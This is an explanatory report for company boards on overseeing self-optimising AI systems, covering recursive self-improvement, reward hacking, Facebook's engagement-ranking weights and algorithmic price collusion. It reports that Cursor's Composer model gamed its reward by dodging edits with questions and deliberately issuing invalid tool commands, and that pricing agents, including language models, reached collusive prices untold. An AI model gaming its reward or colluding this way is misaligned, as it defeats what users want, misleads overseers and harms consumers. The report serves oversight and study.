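# Corporate governance of self-optimising AI systems: what boards should know about objectives, authority and oversight

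## What a self-optimising system is, and what a board does

A self-optimising AI system changes its own later behaviour in pursuit of a measured objective, without a person writing each change. Some retrain on their users' behaviour. Others keep notes on past work, write themselves new tools or alter the code they run on. Corporate governance is how a company's owners, directors and managers divide power among themselves and answer for its use. Self-optimising systems make governance harder because, six months after people approve a system, it may behave in ways that nobody approved while serving customers.

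Most business software behaves the same way until somebody edits it. A payroll program, for example, applies rules that people wrote and pays the same wage for the same hours and tax code. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act but do not bind EU courts, exclude programs of this kind from the legal definition of AI. Plenty of software that meets the definition doesn't change either. The Act says that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission reads this to mean that adaptation is optional. A spam filter that learned from labelled e-mails before release and has not changed since is therefore still AI. An adaptive system, by contrast, can start giving a different answer to the same input. In 2019 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States,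 used the word "locked" for medical software that stops learning before it goes on sale. Until then, it had typically cleared only locked products.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter tests for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human input at each. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist, and the agent must have some means of starting to learn by itself. The survey acknowledges that full autonomy of this sort is an aspiration and not yet the norm. The last test is too strict for a board's purposes because it excludes a model that engineers retrain every night on customer data, even though that model changes overnight without anyone writing the change.

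### What can change

Settings and weights are nearest the surface. Settings are values an engineer could have typed in by hand, and weights are the very large set of numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Cursor, a company that sells a programming assistant, retrains the weights of its Composer model on the behaviour of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Each round starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into scores, a training run adjusts the weights to raise the scores, and automated tests check whether anything has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. A round takes about five hours. By Cursor's own figures, users in a trial on Composer 1.5 kept the model's edits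 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

An agent with stored memory writes what it has learned into files and reads them in later sessions, without changing the model's weights. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an Anthropic product announcement of April 2026, reports that agents at Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce group, made 97% fewer errors on a first attempt once they kept such notes. The figure comes from a customer and was published by its supplier, and the announcement does not explain how Rakuten counted errors. More important for oversight, the product logs every change to the files, shows which agent and session a note came from, and lets a developer restore an earlier version.

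Tools and workflows are an agent's working methods, such as which program it opens for which kind of file. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and routines that agents converge on, then revises the agents' notes. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, used it to help its agents remember workarounds for awkward file types, and completion rates in Harvey's own tests rose about sixfold. The customer chooses whether the revisions take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

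Some systems optimise code rather than workflows. According to Google Cloud, Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to generate variations on a program, scores each one automatically and builds the next round from the best. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had run in production for over a year and was recovering, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Ordinary companies have begun to use AlphaEvolve too, and the news site AlgeriaTech reports a 10.4% gain in routing efficiency at the haulier FM Logistic. In both cases, the AI system rewrote another program rather than itself. Agents that rewrite themselves are so far better known from research than from business, and their advantage is uncertain. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites an experiment in which automatically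 rewriting the code around a model did not consistently beat the simpler method of using the same budget for more computation per question.

The deepest change is to the procedure that trains the next model. AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the development of its own successor. Anthropic now gives its Claude models a much larger share of such work.

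How deeply a change alters a system is a poor guide to how long the change lasts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that a corrected answer disappears when the task ends and that an adjustment of weights during use may last a single session, while changes to an agent's notes, skills and surrounding code accumulate indefinitely. A line in a text file can remain in use after the model has been replaced by retrained versions dozens of times. They also sort systems by who checks each change, from those where a person reviews every change to those where no person reviews any. In nearly everything they surveyed, changes are checked by an automatic signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide on release.

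### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the process that produces AI systems, so that each round can make the next more effective. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for it by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes, in the case of robots, that knowing whether weights, memory or code changed is not enough to answer that question.

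Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on the legal exposure of boards, defines a self-optimising system by three conditions that a director can ask about. The system must durably modify the mechanisms that produce its intelligence. Its ability to modify itself must compound from one round to the next. People must have only limited control over this loop, which the post calls "limited human gating". A system that checks its own work and revises its plan mid-task does not qualify, because engineers still set its architecture and training rules.

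None of the business examples clearly meets all of these conditions. Composer's weights change durably, and automated tests may be the only check between one version and the next, but Cursor's engineers control the training method, and they report no sign that each version is better than the last at improving itself. The agents at Rakuten and Harvey accumulate notes, but the underlying model stays as Anthropic made it. A customer who lets dreaming run without review has loosened the human gate but met neither of the other conditions. Google's data-centre rule is durable, but it does not improve AlphaEvolve. The Gemini speed-up comes closest to compounding, though cutting training time by 1% helps the next round only slightly. Whether it meets the gating condition depends on who at Google approves such a change before a training run uses it.

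The post's own candidate is a hypothetical logistics company's routing agent, which rewrites its scheduling code overnight. If the new code goes live before anyone has read it, the modification is durable and the human gate is weak. Compounding is doubtful, because getting better at planning lorry routes does not by itself make the agent better at rewriting its own code.

Sources disagree about whether anyone has built a system capable of recursive self-improvement. The Stanford post treats it as already in deployment, relying on public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026), however, took the view that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. By the autumn, an article in the National Law Review reported that industry leaders saw the process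 beginning to emerge. Outsiders are badly placed to judge because, as Chen and colleagues note, they know only what the leading laboratories publish about their practice.

For most boards, the dispute matters less than it seems to. The post is most useful for the question it gives them to ask management, which is whether the system can alter its own code or training across releases without a person reviewing each material change, and whether the company logs those changes well enough to reconstruct them. Unreviewed or poorly logged changes can cause trouble long before any improvements compound.

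### Objectives, proxies and reward hacking

A system can only optimise if something defines "better". Its objective is the quantity that people build it or tell it to increase. The European Commission distinguishes this from the system's intended purpose. An office assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department get through its work. The Commission also says objectives can be implicit, meaning that nobody stated them and an observer can only deduce them from what the system does. A company may therefore run a system whose objective isn't written in any of the company's documents.

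Purposes are hard to measure, so companies measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what they want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

Suppose a coding assistant receives 100 requests a day. It gains a point for each edit users accept, loses a point for each edit they reject, and scores nothing when it replies with a question. At first it attempts every job. Users accept 70 edits and reject 30, for a score of 40. After retraining, the assistant asks a question whenever a job looks hard. It attempts 60 jobs, and users accept 57 edits and reject 3, for a score of 54. The score has risen by 35%, but the number of finished jobs has fallen from 70 to 57. A manager who sees only the score will think the retraining succeeded.

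Something close to this happened at Cursor. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The assistant in the invented example drops only the jobs with worse than even odds. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, so editing would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer also learned to avoid low scores on tasks it was likely to fail by deliberately issuing invalid commands to tools, because Cursor had been discarding every example that contained one. Cursor now counts these commands as failures.

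Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in simulation but also harder to get away with. People trying to finish their work object to it, whereas a benchmark would record a higher score, so they argue that each attempted hack works as a bug report. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both hacks arose where it did not. It also depends on someone monitoring a measure other than the reward, in this case the rate of edits.

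Programming is a favourable setting for self-training. Chen and colleagues find that it works where software can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Much of what companies want, such as customers who come back next year, cannot be checked this way. The researchers' scheme also takes the objective as given, and they acknowledge that it cannot show whether the objective is still the right one. Somebody in the company has to decide that, and the board has final authority over the decision.

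### Who does what in a company

Shareholders own a company, but in a large listed one each has a small stake and little ability to monitor the managers. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmueller, 2019) gives the standard account, in which shareholders delegate decisions to managers, who may be tempted to serve themselves, and much of company law is a response to that problem. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending, and oversees the rest. Managers, not directors, run the business, and they choose an AI system, set its objective and decide what it may act on.

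A board delegates its detailed work to small committees of directors. The audit committee deals with the accounts and the outside auditor. At many companies it also oversees the firm-wide process for tracking major risks, unless a separate risk committee does. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US directors' association NACD, advises boards to have management add AI to that process. Internal audit is a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work as management describes them. It usually reports directly to the audit committee, so that an executive cannot suppress its findings.

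Armour and Eidenmueller expected AI to increase the demands on directors. With fewer people making routine decisions, shareholders would have less self-serving conduct to worry about, but more would depend on the few people who set up and test the automated systems. They were writing in 2019 about software that makes predictions. Their argument is stronger for a system that retrains itself, because the setup never ends.

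Boards commonly meet about once a quarter. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out more than 400 versions of Composer between two meetings. Sandlin and colleagues think a quarterly schedule is too slow for AI and suggest that directors ask for reports monthly, or even every two weeks. That would help, but Cursor could still release more than 60 versions in two weeks, more than any board could review. Boards can instead review the limits set on the changes and the evidence that the changes stay within them.

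Directors depend on management for that evidence. The same guide warns of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. Worse, according to the Stanford post, each round of self-modification can overwrite the records that connect an output to a decision and a responsible person, unless the company keeps logs that nobody can alter. Management then has nothing to audit or report, and a board may assume that nothing is wrong. The change log in Anthropic's memory product shows that keeping such a record is feasible, at least for notes in files. Many boards are not close to asking for one. In NACD's 2025 survey of public company boards, which had 211 responses, only 21% said they had audited where their company was using AI.

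### Four questions for any such system

1. What does the system maximise? A good answer names the measured quantity and the thing the company actually wants, and says which other number would move if the two came apart.

2. Who may change or stop it? The National Law Review article recommends a senior individual who has the authority to pause the system and understands it well enough to know when to do so. Supervision would grow with autonomy: a model that drafts e-mails needs little, and a model that may modify its own code needs close, documented attention.

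3. Which duties bind it? A company can hand a task to software and remains responsible for what the software does, under the general law, the rules of its industry and its own strategy. Directors have duties of their own as well, and the author of the Stanford post argues that Delaware's duty of oversight already reaches the board of a logistics firm with a self-rewriting routing agent.

4. How would the board know? The answer should trace a path from the log of changes to a named director or committee, with at least one person along it who did not build the system and does not answer to those who did.

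## Facebook's feed ranking: choosing what the system maximises

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed what its News Feed maximised. A ranking system orders the posts in this feed, which users see when they open the site, by predicting which ones each person will like, comment on or share. Its predictions adjust to people's behaviour without an engineer writing each change, but Facebook's staff choose how much each kind of response counts. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how they made that choice because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal papers to the US securities regulator and to Congress. The technology news site Gizmodo, which has published a guide to the papers, describes them as "unfiltered, if fragmented", so some details may be missing from this account only because they were not in the leak.

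### From a strategy to a table of points

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, announced that Facebook would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people", and would put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses. The announcement also ruled out "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. By the end of the month, the company was publicising a fall in time spent, according to Huddleston (2018) in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*.

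Facebook also had a second motive, which it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the internal papers, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. The company's data scientists never worked out why, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. More conversation between friends would serve both aims, so at first nobody had to say which mattered more.

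Facebook's proxy for meaningful conversation was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and staff built the first version in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN account of the same papers, describes how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes and others extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in return. The weights therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys did not appear to cover the content of the posts and comments.

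At launch, a like earned one point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned five, as did a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment of five different words was roughly enough to qualify. Facebook could multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two accounts differ on replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give five for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.

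In one invented post, a woman tells her friends that her father is home from hospital. In another, a man shares an article claiming that the local school is hiding something from parents.

| Response | Points each | Hospital post | School post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Reactions | 5 | 40 "love" = 200 | 60 "angry" = 300 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 20 reshares = 100 |
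| Significant comments | 30 | 10 comments = 300 | 30 comments = 900 |
| Total | | 250 responses, 700 points | 130 responses, 1,320 points |

The school post scores nearly twice as high with about half as many responses. Most of its lead comes from comments, and the formula gives a comment 30 points whether it is supportive ("so glad he is home, send him our love") or hostile ("you people should be ashamed of yourselves").

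These totals assume that all the responses come from friends, whose responses count in full. If the people arguing are strangers, the school post drops to 396 points and the hospital post ranks higher. The multipliers were therefore a real but limited safeguard, because a longer argument can outweigh them. With 64 comments instead of 30, the strangers' argument scores 702 points and the school post ranks first again. Facebook's actual ranking used predicted responses and many other signals, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. A system that is learning to predict these points will learn to promote arguments wherever arguments draw more comments than good news does, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

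Facebook revised the points several times. By September 2020 it had cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points. Staff then announced that from about 1 October the reaction would be worth nothing, and that deleted comments and single-character comments would stop counting. If everything else stays at its launch value, removing the points for anger reduces the school post's score by 300 to 1,020, still well ahead. The staff who proposed the change had also considered 0.5 points, and they asked the communications department whether one of the two figures was "more externally defendable".

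The angry emoji got much of the press attention, including in Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised the Washington Post's reporting. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that "love" earned the same bonus and was used about 25 times as often, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million for "angry". This fairly corrects any claim that Facebook had singled out anger for reward. But site-wide totals do not show which reactions lift a post about politics, and they leave out comments, which were weighted six times as heavily as any emoji.

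### What staff found, and who decided

The change worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, and an internal research note in November 2019 described it as "beneficial for most metrics". Accounts differ on whether people spent less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, as Zuckerberg had said they would, but the 2019 note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the feed among the increases. A director who saw only one of these findings could have misjudged whether Facebook had sacrificed users' time on the site as it said it would.

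Signs of trouble came within months. In the summer of 2018 data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones going viral and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher investigated and found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. In November 2018 the researcher wrote that the incentives did not appear "to be aligned with our mission".

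In April 2019 two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the ranking change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

Some of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties that had turned to negative campaigning had a reason to blame the algorithm rather than their own strategists. Facebook's own researchers are harder to discount, and they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares" on the platform.

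Staff also proposed remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing that boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

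Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

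Facebook had adopted MSI to improve conversations. By 2020, according to Stepanov, a proposal to improve conversations had to show that it would not lower MSI. She and her colleagues had evidence, a tested remedy and a meeting with the chief executive, but no rule required Facebook to weigh their evidence against the score.

How much of this reached the board is unclear. Zuckerberg chaired the board as well as running the company, so at least one director knew about the trade-off, but neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz says whether he told the others. The nearest evidence comes from a Delaware lawsuit over human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms. The investors' lawyer said that company documents suggested little, if any, board discussion of those problems, according to ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit*. This is one side's description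 of documents about a different risk, so it doesn't establish what directors knew about feed weights.

### Whether engagement is a bad objective

Facebook told the Journal that ranking had not caused the world's divisions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, so the company employs a team to find and limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in ranking. She also said that Facebook had run three tests of it on some users before launch.

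Stone was answering a larger claim than his colleagues had made. They had written that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and parties were responding to this. Independent research on another platform gives the first point considerable support. In a 2025 paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited the ranking at Twitter, now X. They asked participants about the posts that Twitter's engagement-based system chose for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The system's choices contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the system had picked for them.

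Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people more of their own side's views. Stated preferences are also a proxy, with problems of their own.

Two experiments on Meta's platforms seem to point the other way. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran them during the 2020 US election and published them in *Science* in 2023. The first, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other side did not measurably change. The second, *Reshares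 on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions*, removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. These users saw less news from untrustworthy sources and knew less about the news, but again their opinions did not measurably change.

Anyone who claims that feed ranking polarised a country has to account for these careful experiments. Critics have noted that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have left less of it than usual in the ordinary feed used for comparison. A more basic limit is that each experiment changed what some readers saw while publishers and parties went on writing for everyone else's feed. If the main harm came from a party's decision to turn negative, as in the Polish example, both groups of readers would have been exposed to the same negative party, and comparing them could not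 have detected that harm. Three months may also be too short to change an adult's politics, and neither experiment studied teenagers' mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that engagement ranking promotes political posts people would not choose for themselves, but only weak evidence that it changes what they believe. The first finding is reason enough for a board to ask questions, at least at a company that said its strategy was to make people's time on the site more valuable to them.

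### The lawsuits over platform design

Most of the court cases allege that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and hid what it knew about the harm. The cases do not test the 2018 weights directly, but they attach a financial cost to the design of a product built to maximise engagement.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and operating their platforms and failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $6 million to a woman who had used both from a young age, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The plaintiff's lawyers focused on how the services work rather than on the posts people see. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google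 negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under state law on child exploitation.

The largest case ended in a settlement. In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, the first of 29 to try claims that it had broken their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). In the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay states and territories up to $17.1 billion, but it denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12 billion. Meta owes the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. The judge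 approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow" to a company that had earned about $16 billion in the previous quarter.

Several of the terms change the product. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation, and Meta must hide like counts on their posts. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by the states and Meta, will have access to staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. Jennifer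 King of Stanford noted that the deal does not restrict infinite scroll. It also does not settle the claims of individuals and school districts.

Shareholders have had less success against Meta's leaders over these harms, at least so far:

- In April 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim by James McRitchie, an investor who argued that directors should weigh the damage Meta does to society and to shareholders' other investments. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, the judge held, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*.
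- The Delaware court paused the trafficking and exploitation suit in June 2024 to wait for cases in Texas and California, as Montgomery (2024), in *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*, reports.
- On 17 November 2026 a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders, citing the $17 billion settlement and alleging that they had deliberately designed the platforms to addict teenagers. Berg (2026), in *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*, reported the filing.

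The November suit is the most relevant to feed ranking. The shareholder, Matt Eisner, alleges that Meta's representatives told the public its algorithms encouraged meaningful interactions when the company had designed them to favour toxic behaviour as well. He also claims that misleading statements inflated the share price, so Meta overpaid when it bought back its shares. Playtech's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on Forbes, adds that a federal judge dismissed a similar suit by Eisner in October 2024 because he had not shown an economic loss. He has yet to prove the new allegations in court.

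Zuckerberg has also avoided personal liability in 25 of the suits brought on behalf of children. Stempel reports in *Meta's Zuckerberg not liable in lawsuits over social media harm to children* that in November 2024 the judge found too little detail about what Zuckerberg himself had done wrong and held that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient".

People often confuse these cases with a privacy suit against Meta's directors, which had nothing to do with feed ranking. Pension funds and other shareholders accused the directors of ignoring a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on protecting users' data, a failure that led to a $5 billion fine in 2019. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that a judge let the main claims proceed that year. The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025, but the two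 sides settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the court never ruled on whether the directors had failed in their oversight. The terms were not announced in court. A person familiar with the talks expected the directors' liability insurance to cover the cost, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek report that draws on the Financial Times.

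### What a board can approve

Directors can approve a short document that explains how the metric follows from the strategy and why management thinks the metric tracks it, even if they are not equipped to decide whether a comment should be worth 30 points or 20. At Facebook in 2018, such a document would have started with the aim of promoting interactions that people value. Management would then have described the survey of 69,000 people, acknowledged that it had not asked about the content of posts, and ended with the table of points. The document should also state what finding would show that the metric no longer tracked the strategy. An obvious candidate is users saying that their feeds had got worse, which Facebook had found by the summer of 2018.

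A counter-metric is a second measure that must not worsen while the first improves. Suppose an online clothes shop wants customers who come back next year, and its recommendation system maximises sales per visit as a proxy. The board approves two counter-metrics, the share of goods that customers return and the share of new customers who buy again within 90 days. It also approves a rule that no new version stays live if returns rise by more than half a percentage point, whatever happens to sales. If the system learns to recommend dresses that photograph well but fit badly, sales and returns both rise, and once returns pass the limit the shop withdraws the version until somebody explains the increase.

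A company has to set its limit on false content before anyone knows how much that limit will reduce engagement. On Stepanov's account, Facebook's rule in 2020 protected the engagement score instead. A board might still make the business judgement to accept some false content in return for more conversation, but it should see figures for both before it decides.

Companies usually test a new version by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. Counter-metrics drawn from such a test miss changes in how suppliers, publishers or competitors behave, because those changes affect both groups of users. Facebook's researchers learned of such changes among political parties in Poland and Spain by talking to the parties. At least one measure reported to the board should therefore come from outside these tests, such as a regular survey of the product's suppliers.

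The weights also need a named owner. At Facebook, the ranking team, the integrity team, the communications department and the chief executive all influenced them. An owner would record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the counter-metrics. If management wanted to breach a limit, the owner would have to take a dispute like Stepanov's to a board committee. Facebook already had surveys, trials and a team looking for harm, but their findings seem to have gone only to the executive who wanted the score to rise.

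Even that might have changed little at Meta, because Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes (dpa-AFX, *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis*, 2026) and can replace directors who oppose him. The other directors could still have asked for a written description of the trade-off, and the minutes would now show what they said about it.

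## Pricing algorithms: a profit objective meets the law

Facebook had to invent a score for meaningful conversation, but a company that automates its prices can use profit, which is already close to what its shareholders want. However, a profit figure doesn't show whether the money was made legally. A shop can make more money by serving customers better or by fixing prices with a competitor, which is a crime in the United States. If a system learns from profit alone, nothing in its objective favours the legal method.

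Sellers who collude keep prices above the competitive level, typically by punishing anyone who undercuts the others. People usually have to talk to each other to arrange this, and prosecutors can use their messages as evidence. Pricing programs may be able to collude without communicating.

### How a program learns to keep prices high

Most laboratory studies use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face, such as the prices that it and its rival charged yesterday, and a column for each price it could charge today. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each day's trading, the program corrects one cell:

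Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the situation and a is the price the program charged, so Q(s, a) is the cell it corrects.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how far one day's result moves the estimate.
- π is the profit earned that day.
- δ, the discount factor, is also between 0 and 1, and gives the value of tomorrow's profit relative to today's.
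- s′ is the situation the next day, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in its row, across every price a′ the program could charge then.

The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated profit. Now and then it tries another at random to learn what the other prices earn.

Suppose two petrol stations charge $4 a gallon and earn $100 a day each. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, staying at $4 indefinitely is worth $1,000. One station's program tries $3.90, which is also listed in its table as worth $1,000. The station takes customers from its rival and earns $140 that day. But the rival tends to respond with its own cut, so the program's best estimate of the value from the next day on is only $850. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the new estimate for the cut is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (140 + 0.9 × 850), or $990.50. Although the cut earned an extra $40 that day, its estimated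 value is now lower than that of staying at $4. If both programs learn this, both stay at $4, although nobody told them to cooperate and they exchanged no messages.

The economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello made this possibility famous in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They measured collusion as:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

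A score of 0 means full competition, and a score of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single owner would. If the two petrol stations would each earn $60 a day under competition and $110 under one owner, then earning $100 each gives a score of (100 − 60) / (110 − 60), or 0.8.

In the economists' simulation, two Q-learning programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, rated the result only a "weak positive", but called it surprising that four programs still colluded. Researchers still dispute how much the retaliatory price cuts matter, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) is a recent audit of that mechanism.

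The programs were also slow to settle, needing about a million rounds, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). A petrol station that changed its price every hour would take about 114 years to complete that many.

### Evidence from petrol stations and language models

German petrol stations provide the best-known evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, as *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) recounts, and Assad and co-authors studied what happened to margins. Stations do not announce which software they use, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The increase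 was 28% in the 2020 version of the study and took about a year to appear.

If the software had only predicted demand better, the isolated stations should have gained as well. Softer competition is therefore the likelier explanation, though the researchers could not see the software. Hourly price changes amount to fewer than 9,000 rounds a year, so basic Q-learning starting from scratch cannot account for the result. More advanced programs might, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* found that some learn collusive prices much faster than the programs Calvano and co-authors studied, at least in some runs.

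Language models don't need the long training that older pricing programs did. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had them set prices in a simulated market and told them to pursue long-run profit, without telling them to collude. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved those prices up or down. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this work got attention because language models avoid the slow training and vulnerability to exploitation by rivals that made the older programs doubtful candidates for real use.

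Economists have good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices. It also reports that collusion broke down when researchers moved programs to a market they hadn't trained in, and that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep trying enough random prices. Another study traced the high prices to a design choice in basic Q-learning, which corrects only its estimate for the price it has just charged.

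Most language-model experiments are limited because they put nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real competitors differ in software, data and patience. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests these differences one at a time and concludes that collusion between AI agents is fragile. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets in which sellers run different models.

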